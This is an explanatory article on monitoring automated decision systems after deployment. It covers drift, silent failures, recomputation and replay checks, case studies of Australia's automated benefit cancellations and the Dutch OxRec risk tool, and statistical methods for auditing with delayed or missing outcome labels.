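# Monitoring automated decision systems after deployment: detecting drift, staffing the review and keeping it independent

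## How an automated decision system can go wrong after it is deployed

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or recommends them to someone who decides. Banks use these systems to approve loans, hospitals to raise alerts about patients, and welfare agencies to pay or stop benefits. Some apply a formula that a legislature wrote, while others use machine learning to derive a rule from past cases. The organisation that supplies a system (the provider) is often not the one that uses it (the deployer).

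Governments disagree about how much of a decision software must take over to count as automated decision-making. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgment, even one that only shows the official a score. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, applies its rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) points out that the higher standards in European data protection law cover only solely automated decisions. The broad definition is better for finding errors, because a wrong score can do most of its harm by misleading an official who trusts it.

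*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a machine learning model as a function learned from data. The system also includes everything that puts the model to use: the data feeds, the surrounding software, and the people who run it and act on its results. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong decision even when the model works correctly.

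### Validation, monitoring and audit

Validation is the testing of a system before its first use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026 with two other US bank regulators, treats validation before use as the norm. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. Monitoring is the checking that continues for as long as the system runs. A bank monitors a model to see whether it still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions may have changed. An audit is a separate examination. Under the guidance, internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's checking is rigorous and whether its staff follow their own policies, but they do not repeat the validation.

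The bank regulators count monitoring as part of validation, but using the two terms separately makes it easier to ask whether someone could have found a given failure on the first day. Monitoring is necessary even after good validation because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

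A hypothetical benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month. Its system scores each claim for how likely it is to be incorrect, then places 60% of claims in a low band, 30% in a medium band and 10% in a high band. Investigators examine only the 1,000 high-band claims. To validate the system, the agency would run it on old claims it already knew to be correct or incorrect. To monitor it, staff would check the incoming claims, the scores and the investigators' findings every month. An auditor from outside the team would ask whether those monthly checks took place, whether they could have caught a serious fault, and what anyone did about the problems they found.

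### Drift

Much of the research on systems that go wrong after deployment concerns drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, in its outputs, or in how its inputs relate to the true outcome. The usual starting point is a piece of probability. Let X stand for the features of a case, such as an applicant's income and type of work. Let Y stand for the outcome label, the truth about the case that emerges later, such as whether the applicant repaid the loan. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and outcome, and it splits into two factors:

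P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes the mix of cases that arrive. P(Y|X), which a predictive model estimates, is the probability of each outcome for a case with given features.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a lender opens a branch in a seaside town, and many more of its applicants now have irregular earnings, but an applicant of any given kind is as likely to repay as before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, rents rise sharply, and people with irregular earnings default more often, even though their applications look the same as last year's. The two can look alike at first, as some invented figures show.

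| | Applicants with irregular earnings | Default rate, steady earnings | Default rate, irregular earnings | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| After covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |
| After concept drift | 20% | 2% | 22% | 6.0% |

In both cases the lender sees defaults climb from 3.6% to 6.0%. After the covariate shift, a model that put the risk at 2% and 10% still estimates every applicant's risk correctly, and the lender has a riskier set of customers. After the concept drift, the same model understates the risk of one applicant in five by more than half. Covariate shift can do more harm when a kind of applicant was rare in the training data, because the model's estimate for them rests on very few cases and the error only starts to matter when many of them apply.

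The boundary between the two depends on what the system records. Suppose that the applicants with irregular earnings include some with work already arranged for next season, who default 5% of the time, and some without, who default 25% of the time. The application form does not ask. If three quarters have work arranged, the group's default rate is 10%. If the share falls to 15%, the rate is 22%, exactly the concept drift in the table, though nobody in either subgroup has become any less reliable. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves the general point. With an unrecorded variable C,

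P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,C) P(C|X), summed over the values of C,

and a shift in how common those values are can move P(Y|X) even when every underlying mechanism stays fixed. So an apparent change in how people behave may be a change in who they are, along a dimension that the form leaves out.

Some papers use these terms in other senses. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X,Y), including covariate shift. *CaDrift* (2026) divides it into "real" drift, where P(Y|X) changes, and "virtual" drift, where only P(X) changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves the term for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. It also defines label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y), the features typical of each outcome, does not. In winter, for example, more people have influenza but its symptoms stay the same, so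 a patient with a fever and a cough is more likely to have it than in July. This is a change in P(Y|X), so it also counts as concept drift if the term simply means any such change.

Drift also varies in speed, and *CaDrift* sets out the standard terms. Abrupt drift happens in a single step, as when a new income limit takes effect overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns both appear for a time, as might happen when an agency accepts two versions of a form for six months. Incremental drift is a small change at every step, as when inflation steadily reduces the value of a fixed sum. In recurrent drift, an old pattern returns, as seasonal work does each year.

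### Failures that involve no drift

The software computes an output f(X) from a case's features X. The distribution P(X)P(Y|X) describes only the cases and their outcomes. It does not cover f itself, nor the law that the software has to follow, nor how people use the result. A system can therefore show off-track behaviour, meaning any departure from what its owners specified or had authority to do, even when P(X) and P(Y|X) have not changed.

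The simplest cause is a coding error present from the start. For example, a programmer might treat yearly income as monthly, which makes a group of poor claimants look rich. Comparing this month's results with last month's will never reveal the error, because both are wrong in the same way. The Dutch probation service's risk-scoring tool had faults of this kind.

A system can also go wrong when the law changes and nobody updates the code. An unusually well-documented example is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which dates from 2018. Under the framework, unemployed people must attend appointments, search for jobs and complete other tasks to receive income support. Someone who keeps failing to do so enters a "penalty zone", where a third failure means losing the payment, waiting four weeks and applying again. At that point an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse.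 If the official recorded that they did not, the computer cancelled the payment automatically.

Until April 2022 automatic cancellation followed the statute, under which the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances, but nobody changed the software or the procedure to let them do so. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the automatic cancellations continued unlawfully until July 2024 and affected 964 people. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a neighbouring section of the act after the head of the employment department had decided to pause cancellations.

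The employment department had meant the amendment to match existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 but accepted the department's view that its processes could stay as they were. Both bodies ran quality checks. The department tested its software against business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that these tests ever compared the software with the law. Services Australia had a procedure for catching decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff assumed the law supported the automatic cancellations.

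This case can be made to fit the formula by defining Y as "the lawful decision", since P(Y|X) then did change in April 2022. But that definition would not have helped anyone detect the fault at the time, because the people who judged which decisions were lawful shared the mistake, so their labels would not have changed. Monitoring the system's outputs for unusual movement would not have helped either, because the outputs stayed the same when they should have changed.

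The case also shows a problem with definitions that exclude simple software. Canada's guide excludes systems that follow rules set in legislation without replacing anyone's judgment. That fairly described the cancellation step before the amendment, but afterwards the same code replaced a judgment that officials were supposed to make. The US bank regulators' definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software altogether.

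The software can also change without the deployer's knowledge while the law stays the same. When a provider retrains its model or changes how it treats a blank field, the function f(X) applied to the agency's claims changes from one day to the next. The Federal Reserve and other regulators warn that banks may never receive a vendor's code, data or methods. People subject to the decisions can have even less access to information. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* cites an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual property law protected it.

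Few of these updates need a full new review, but it is hard to say which ones do. Canada exempts security patches, routine maintenance and any retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions. For US agencies, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal test for when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies and so requires fresh legal process. He would pair the test with a dossier that records, among other things, the system's versions. The dossier seems more urgent than the test, because nobody can judge whether an update was material without knowing that it took place.

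A change further upstream can have the same effect. If the tax office switches from sending the benefits agency monthly earnings to sending weekly ones, the recorded incomes of thousands of claimants fall by about three quarters. On a chart this looks like a large, sudden covariate shift, even though the claimants' actual earnings haven't changed.

An accurate system can also go wrong when people use it beyond its intended purpose. The bank regulators note that a sound model with accurate outputs still carries high risk when people misapply it. Suppose that a manager at the benefits agency decides to suspend payment on every high-band claim until the investigation is over. Many of those claims will turn out to be correct. When the agency used the score only to allocate investigators' time, a false suspicion wasted some hours of work and inconvenienced the claimant, but now it leaves a household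 without its income. A check on accuracy would not detect this problem, because the score is as accurate as before. Canada treats a new client population, or the delivery of a different service, as a significant modification that calls for a new impact assessment, and this seems right even when the code is identical.

Finally, a system's decisions can alter the data on which it is later retrained. Naveed and colleagues list such feedback loops among the causes of problems in production. The benefits agency finds out the truth only about the claims it investigates, so its records describe P(X,Y) only within the high band. If people with two part-time jobs start making the same mistake on the form and the system scores their claims low, no investigator will open them. When the agency retrains the system, it must decide how to treat the 9,000 claims a month that nobody examined. If it leaves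 them out, the training data will contain no evidence about people with two jobs. If it counts them as correct, which is tempting because it supplies far more data, the retrained system will rate two-job claims as especially safe, and the mistake will become harder to find with every round of retraining.

People also respond to decisions. Once advisers learn that a certain answer tends to trigger an investigation, they will suggest wording it differently. The answer is then no longer as informative as it was, and the system has caused its own concept drift.

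### Why the failures are silent

When ordinary software breaks, somebody usually notices because a page does not load or an error message appears. Naveed and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for cases where a machine learning system remains available and returns technically valid responses while its predictions or its fairness get worse. Engineers who watch only response times and error rates will miss these failures. The Australian case suggests that software without any machine learning can also fail silently.

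Suppose a fault in the benefits agency's software wrongly moves 300 claims out of the high band and 300 others into it. The bands still hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the claims, and investigators still receive 1,000 files, each with a plausible score. In time they will find fewer incorrect claims than before, but they could easily attribute the drop to claimants becoming more careful. Nobody will complain about the 300 incorrect claims that were missed, and the 300 people investigated needlessly each know only about their own case, so they cannot tell a software fault from bad luck.

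Errors that go unnoticed are more serious when they can multiply. A faulty program makes the same mistake in every case that meets its conditions, whereas a tired official makes scattered ones. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, warns that a single error in design or operation could produce a very large number of invalid decisions. A fault in 2% of the benefits agency's claims affects 200 people a month, or 2,400 a year.

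Even so, the total may be hard to see in an organisation's statistics. The 964 unlawful cancellations in Australia averaged about 36 a month over some 27 months, in an employment programme with a caseload of 699,105 people in May 2025. In each case, an official had recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, and the computer had responded as its programmers intended. Their records looked the same as those of the lawful cancellations from before April 2022.

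## Setting a baseline and checking the system against its specification

People detect silent failures by comparing the system's decisions with something else, such as last year's decisions or the rule the system was meant to apply. In a monitoring plan, an organisation decides what to compare, how often, and who will act on the result.

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on how organisations monitor machine learning, including 37 academic sources and 39 websites of monitoring tools. They found that software already does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still mostly choose what to measure and interpret alerts by hand. There is little evidence that any of this works. Of the 78 sources that present a method or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live use. One vendor advertises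 more than 10 billion monitored predictions, but that figure does not measure how many faults its product caught. Because field trials offer little guidance, anyone drawing up a monitoring plan has to reason about which faults each check could catch.

### Drawing up the plan

The plan begins with a list of every system that influences decisions and the version of each in use. For its January 2026 report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) asked the country's three probation organisations which algorithms they used, and received a list of seven. Four estimated the risk that someone would reoffend, two matched people to community-service placements or forensic care, and one screened for mild intellectual disability. The organisations did not regard OxRec, the risk-scoring tool they applied in every advisory case, as an AI system because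 it does not keep learning after release, so a list limited to "AI" would have left it out. The version entry should cover settings and data feeds as well as code, since moving a cut-off from 50% to 45% changes decisions even if the code stays the same.

For each decision, staff should log the date, the system version, the inputs, the score, the resulting category and what the official did with it. The logged inputs must be the values the software received at the time. Suppose a claimant reports an income to the hypothetical benefits agency in March and corrects it in June. If the agency kept only the corrected figure, anyone recalculating the March score would get a different answer and wrongly suspect a fault. The agency should also keep the figure as it arrived from the tax office, before any conversion. Otherwise nobody can tell a mistake in converting weekly pay to monthly pay from a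 real fall in earnings. Some laws require logs of this kind. The logs also contain sensitive personal data, and ten of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report privacy as an obstacle to monitoring, so the plan should state who may open the logs and when staff will delete them.

Staff next choose a baseline, which is the period, dataset or specification they compare current behaviour with. Suppose the share of claims in the agency's high band rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. The change would never look like more than noise when compared with the previous month, but a comparison with January would show a rise of 2.4 points after a year, or about 240 extra investigations a month.

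| Baseline | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | Sudden changes in cases, data feeds or software | Slow drift, and any error present in both months |
| Same month last year | Sudden changes, without mistaking a seasonal pattern for a fault | Any error present in both years |
| First months of operation | Slow drift as well as sudden change | Any error present at launch |
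| Results of validation before release | Differences between the tested system and the running one | Flaws in the validation itself |
| Written specification | Coding errors of any age, and updates that break a rule | A specification that is itself unlawful or inaccurate |

Data from last month, last year and the first months of operation all record the system's own behaviour, so reviewers need a baseline from outside the running software to detect an error that was present at launch.

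The agency then decides what to measure. It wants to know how many incorrect claims the system misses and how many correct ones it flags, but investigators may take months to establish the truth and never open most files. Meanwhile, staff can watch a proxy, such as the share of claims in the high band. Naveed and colleagues distinguish a property of interest from its proxy and point out that a shift in a model's outputs is visible without outcome labels but does not establish that the model has become less accurate. If the high band grows from 10% to 13% of claims, a fault may be inflating the scores, or more claims may be incorrect and the system may be working well. The share can also stay the same while accuracy falls, as it did when 300 claims swapped bands.

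For each proxy, it is worth recording which property it stands in for, what else could change it, and when outcome labels will allow a check. Organisations seem to favour properties they can observe quickly. Shifts in inputs and outputs, for which there are many statistical measures, were among the properties monitored most often in the reviewed sources. Concept drift, which is hard to establish without outcome labels, was monitored least often, in two of the 94 sources.

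Every measure also needs to be calculated separately for subgroups. Suppose that claimants with two jobs make up 5% of claims, and a fault doubles their chance of being placed in the high band from 10% to 20%. The share of all claims in the high band rises only from 10% to 10.5%. The groups to watch include those that the law protects and those that the software handles by a separate rule, because each extra rule could introduce a coding error.

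A threshold is the value at which somebody has to act. For software that applies a fixed rule, a single unexplained mismatch with that rule should trigger action, because it means that the program, the data or the specification needs correcting. A proxy such as the high-band share moves by chance every month, so its threshold has to balance false alarms against delays in detecting real faults. Staff should set that threshold before they see the month's figures, so that they aren't tempted to choose one that explains away the result.

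Each threshold needs a named owner with the authority to restrict or stop the system. In the 2026 review, 30 sources reported gaps in skills or unclear responsibilities, and 31 reported trouble tracing a fault to its cause.

How often to check the system depends on how much harm can build up between checks. Real-time checks are not always better than scheduled ones. Naveed and colleagues base the choice on how quickly evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what the check costs and how much judgment it takes. The agency might recalculate a sample of decisions every month, rerun its test cases after every update, and review accuracy whenever a batch of investigations closes.

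### Recomputation

Recomputation tests only whether the software does what its specification requires, so it needs no outcome labels. Someone independent of the programmers takes a sample of logged decisions, works out from the written specification what each result should have been, and compares those results with the system's. The reviewer should not read the program first, because that makes it easy to repeat the program's mistakes, and should start from the original application rather than values the program derived.

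A spreadsheet is enough to check a benefit rule or a simple scoring formula. Nobody can work out a large machine learning model's score by hand, but a reviewer can rebuild the inputs from the source documents, run them through a separate copy of the approved model and see whether the live system gives the same score. This tests the rest of the system but not the model itself.

The right sample size depends on how rare a fault the agency wants to find. If a fault affects a share p of decisions, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions include at least one affected decision is

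1 − (1 − p)^n.

Recalculating 150 randomly chosen cases gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error if a fault affects 2% of decisions, but if it affects 0.1%, the same chance takes about 3,000 cases. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find errors in rarely used rules. Staff should add deliberately chosen cases, with at least one for each branch of the rules and some on either side of every cut-off. They should compare scores as well as categories, because many wrong scores still fall in the right category.

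A recalculation is only as reliable as the specification it uses. In Australia, recalculating from the employment department's outdated business rules would presumably have confirmed all 964 unlawful cancellations. The reviewer therefore needs the statute or the published formula, and help from someone who can interpret it.

### Replay

In replay, staff keep a fixed set of cases and run them through the system again after every update. If the software always treats the same input the same way, any difference in the results comes from a change in the system, not from a change in who is applying. Because providers do not announce every update, staff should also replay the set on a schedule.

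Staff need to work out the expected answers for the test cases by recomputation. If they store whatever the system produced on its first day, a later replay won't catch mistakes it has made from the start. The expected answers also have to change when the rules do. In the Australian case, the software would have passed an unrevised set of test cases every month until July 2024.

Some systems, including many that use language models, can give different results for the same case. A single rerun then proves little. Suppose that the old version recommends approving a certain claim in 9 runs out of 10, and the new version in 7 out of 10. Chance could easily produce that gap. If the counts are 90 and 70 out of 100, the gap is 0.20 and its standard error is

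√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.055.

The gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Staff can also run the unchanged version twice to learn how much the results vary on their own. However, running one claim 100 times gives no information about any other claim. With a limited budget, it is usually better to run many cases a few times each, then repeat those whose results seem to have changed. Totals for the whole set can hide changes in individual cases, because ten new approvals and ten new refusals leave the approval rate unchanged.

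### OxRec

The Dutch probation organisations had too few software tests to catch the faults in OxRec, which produced wrong scores from its introduction in 2018. A probation officer enters 13 facts about a suspect or convicted person, such as age, sex, income and drug misuse. The software adds up a weight for each answer and converts the total into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. Officers used OxRec just over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and they include the result in their advice to prosecutors and courts.

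The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid examined the program, its design documents and its version history, and found three faults that dated from the launch. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which made prisoners look less likely to reoffend and everyone else more likely. For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of the published model's 0.571. It also treated anyone held for less than six months as if they had not been in prison.

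The wrong drug weight had a limited effect. OxRec uses a Cox regression, which multiplies a baseline rate of reoffending by the exponential of the total of the weights. The missing 0.059 therefore lowers a drug user's estimated rate by about 6%. Before a later adjustment for the Dutch population, this reduces a risk of 42% to 40%.

The six-month error happened to do no damage because the swap sent short-term prisoners back to the correct formula. A reviewer who recomputed only the score of a short-term prisoner without a drug problem, working from the organisations' own design, would have found nothing wrong. Repairing only the swap would have given short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time, which is a good reason to replay the whole set of test cases after a repair.

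OxRec's developers derived it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners and, before the Dutch launch, validated it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. In the Dutch test, a randomly chosen reoffender had a 68% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, against 75% in Sweden. The model also overstated the risk, so the developers scaled all its predictions down. This validation tested the formula, but the faults were in the program that the probation organisations ran. Seena Fazel, one of the developers, said in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the original developers had no part in the local software.

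The organisations never repeated the validation after the launch. No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and the people who understood them were spread across the three organisations. Officers could not see the weights, so they could not have noticed that one was wrong.

The published OxRec formula was available as an outside baseline throughout. Anyone who had entered a long-term prisoner's 13 answers into it would have got a different number from the one on the officer's screen. Comparing the tool's scores with its own past scores would not have revealed the error, because the average scores for prisoners in 2019 and 2024 could have matched exactly while both were too low. The officers' agreement with the tool was also weak evidence that it was accurate. Their final judgment matched its result 78% of the time, but the software showed them the score immediately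 before asking for that judgment.

### How many scores were in the wrong category

To estimate the effect, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid generated all roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. It calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation software did it. For general reoffending, the software put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category, 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, the share was about 6%.

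The inspectors' press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives "approximately a quarter" of recommendations, while DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) gives 20%. The full report's 21% is the best figure, but it is a share of possible combinations, not of people or recommendations. It also includes the effect of migration background and severe mental illness, two traits that the Dutch version left out, so correcting the code alone would not bring it to zero.

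Counting every combination once gives rare kinds of people as much weight as common ones. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no trait, so half the combinations should include it, but Fazel puts its prevalence at no more than 3% in comparable samples. Three of the four lengths of detention on the form are six months or more, so long-term prisoners, whose risk the swap understated, make up most of the combinations. That probably explains much of why the inspectors found the score too low in 75% of them. The real caseload includes suspects and convicted people who were never in prison. The swap raised their scores, so overestimates could be more common than underestimates in this group.

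Fazel told NL Times that the inspectors had overstated the effect. He and his colleagues had found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent, using simulated data for 100,000 people. The two findings could both be correct, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If one man should score 52% but gets 46%, and another should score 46% but gets 52%, the average error is zero even though both men are in the wrong category.

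The inspectors' figures for general reoffending have the same feature. Their underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and their overestimates 6.2. If 75% of scores were too low and the rest too high, the average difference is

0.75 × (−4.9) + 0.25 × 6.2 ≈ −2.1 points,

while the average size of an error, ignoring its direction, is

0.75 × 4.9 + 0.25 × 6.2 ≈ 5.2 points.

If 65% of scores were too low instead of 75%, and errors in each direction were as large as before, the average difference would shrink to about −1 point. The average size of an error would rise slightly, to 5.4 points.

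Even small errors can move people near a cut-off into a different category. For violent reoffending, the inspectors' underestimates averaged 1 point and their overestimates 0.8 points, yet about 6% of combinations changed category.

In his published remarks, Fazel does not say whether he let errors cancel out or which kind of reoffending he measured. If his 1% was the average size of an error for general reoffending, it does conflict with the inspectors' result, and probably far fewer than 21% of people were in the wrong category. Recalculating actual clients' scores since 2018 from the answers officers entered at the time would settle the question, but the inspectors did not do this.

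Such a recalculation would show how many scores were wrong, but not whether the advice was wrong too. The state secretary wrote in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), that nobody can now establish whether officers would have advised differently, because a human judgment cannot be reconstructed afterwards. If officers had recorded their own estimate in the software before seeing the score, there would at least be some evidence.

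The inspectors warned the probation organisations in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. The government told parliament that the pause needed preparation because it changed the daily work of many officers (Tweede Kamer, 2026). At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause, though the swap had been corrected for part of that time. Staff can stop using a system sooner if the monitoring plan already sets out how they will work without it. During the pause, officers rely on their own structured assessment, with safeguards such as a check by a colleague.

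The organisations will verify the whole program before they use OxRec again, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. This can establish whether the software follows its formula, but not whether weights based on Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009 suit Dutch suspects today. It also cannot show how much harm comes from entering different facts under the same names. For example, the developers counted only paid work as a job, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. Answering both questions requires comparing the predictions with what people went on to do.

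## Measuring errors when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the decision

To check a system's predictions, an organisation needs outcome labels, which record what actually happened, but it often cannot get good ones. A lender has to wait months or years after approving a loan to find out whether the borrower defaults. In other cases, waiting longer does not help. A benefits agency learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, leads to treatment that may prevent the event the software predicted. Some labels are also wrong because the person who assigned them made a mistake or already knew the system's score.

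### Outcomes that arrive late

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome label the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks in card fraud, until customers report payments they did not make, and months or years in some clinical uses. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. The shortest typical wait for an outcome label was one to three days, for a transfer to intensive care, and the longest was two to eight weeks, for a confirmed diagnosis.

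Labels that arrive early are misleading. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 two-year loans in January, and 60 of the borrowers will default, 20 of them within six months. If the lender counts every loan not yet in default as good, its July figures show a default rate of 2%, when the true rate is 6%. Counting only finished loans is worse, because few borrowers have had time to repay. If five have repaid early, 20 of the 25 finished loans are defaults, a rate of 80%.

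A fair comparison is between these loans and older loans at the same age. If 12 of the previous January's 1,000 loans had defaulted by July, 20 defaults is a reason to look closer, although chance could still explain the difference because the numbers are so small.

Staff can also watch an outcome that arrives sooner. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well it predicts survival to day five. A lender could use missed payments in the first three months. This check only detects faults that also affect the early outcome. If borrowers keep up their payments until a low introductory interest rate ends in the second year, the first three months won't show the problem. Software can estimate accuracy without labels, but only under assumptions that concept drift can make false.

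### Outcomes that nobody checks

Some outcomes are never observed because of the decision itself, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using the example of bail. If a defendant cannot pay bail and stays in jail until trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

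Missing outcomes can be estimated from labelled cases with the same recorded features only if the decision-maker did not use information that the record lacks, such as something a judge noticed in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses cases where the decision-maker did use such information and, without further assumptions, obtains only a range of possible answers.

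The range can be too wide to help. Suppose investigators at the hypothetical benefits agency examine only a month's 1,000 high-band claims and find that 300 are incorrect. The share of all incorrect claims that the system caught could be anywhere from about 3% (300 of 9,300), if all 9,000 unexamined claims are incorrect too, to 100%, if none of them are. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking the labels that AI assigns to records such as job postings, describes checking only the flagged records as common practice.

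A random audit narrows the range. The agency draws 450 of the 9,000 unflagged claims at random and investigates them as thoroughly as the others. Nine turn out to be incorrect. Each sampled claim stands for 9,000/450 = 20 claims, so the system missed about 9 × 20 = 180 incorrect claims.

| | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band (all investigated) | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Low and medium bands (estimated from 450 files) | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
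| All claims | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

The system therefore caught about 300/480 = 62.5% of the incorrect claims. The 300 is a complete count, so the sampling uncertainty comes entirely from the nine errors found in the sample. A Wilson interval, a standard method that works well with small counts, gives an error rate of 1.06% to 3.76% among unflagged claims. The system therefore missed between 95 and 338 incorrect claims and caught between 47% and 76% of them. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to reject the idea that the system misses almost nothing.

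The agency might prefer to look harder where it expects more errors. It could sample 250 of the 3,000 medium-band claims, so that each stands for 12, and 200 of the 6,000 low-band claims, so that each stands for 30. If it finds ten incorrect claims in the medium band and two in the low band, the estimate is

10 × 12 + 2 × 30 = 180.

Without the weights, 12 errors in 450 files would give an estimate of 240 missed claims, which is a third too high. More audits would not correct this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which studies human audits of scores given by software, proves that when the scores influence which cases people audit, an estimate that ignores this can converge on a wrong value however many audits follow. The remedy, as above, is to weight each audited case by one divided by its probability of selection.

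Staff have to know that probability, so *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* recommends logging it when they choose the case. A file opened because a neighbour telephoned may expose a serious fault, but it does not belong in the estimate because its probability of being chosen is unknown.

The paper also recommends a minimum audit rate in every segment of the caseload. If claimants with two jobs make 5% of claims, a random sample of 450 claims will include only about 22 of theirs. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 22, the group's error rate could still be almost 13%, so the agency needs a separate, larger sample of this group before it can call the system fair to them.

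The 450 randomly audited files add 45% to the investigators' caseload, and 441 people whose claims were correct have to answer questions. A lender can do the equivalent by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. This costs the lender money and may leave some borrowers with debts they cannot pay. The lender would therefore have to keep the loans small and exclude the riskiest applicants, so it would still not learn whether those applicants would have repaid.

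### How many cases an audit needs

An audit that gives a usable estimate for one month may be far too small to reveal a change. If the error rate among unflagged claims rises from 2% to 3%, the system misses 270 claims a month instead of 180. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each of the two periods is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a change when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of noticing a real change of this size. With 2% and 3%,

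n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

At 450 files a month, the agency would need eight and a half months of audits before the change and as many after it. If it compared one month with another, it would have about a one in six chance of noticing the difference. With two samples of 450, it could reliably detect only a rise from 2% to about 5.5% or more.

The number of cases required grows quickly as the change gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800 cases in each period. The agency can review fewer cases if it compares the new rate with a fixed standard of 2% instead of an earlier sample, which has its own sampling error. It then needs about 1,750 cases to detect a rise to 3%, and about 6,600 to detect a rise to 2.5%.

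Recomputation can usually find coding errors with far fewer cases. The agency needs the large samples to learn whether a correctly programmed score still predicts the truth.

### Labels that are wrong

Every calculation so far treats the investigators' findings as true. If they are even slightly unreliable, the estimate of a rare error can be badly off. Suppose investigators overlook 10% of incorrect claims and wrongly condemn 1% of correct ones. With a true error rate of 2%, the rate they report is

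0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.78%.

The agency would then estimate 250 missed claims instead of 180. Most of the error comes from the 1% rate, because it applies to the 98% of claims that are correct. If the agency knows both error rates, it can calculate the true rate: (0.0278 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 2%. It can estimate the error rates by having a panel of experienced staff re-examine some files in depth.

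Label errors do more harm when they depend on the system's output. An investigator who sees that a claim scored 95 out of 100 may keep searching until they find something. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which software predicts which patients will need to return to hospital, and emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit those it has rated high-risk. The label then partly repeats the prediction, so the software looks more accurate than it is.

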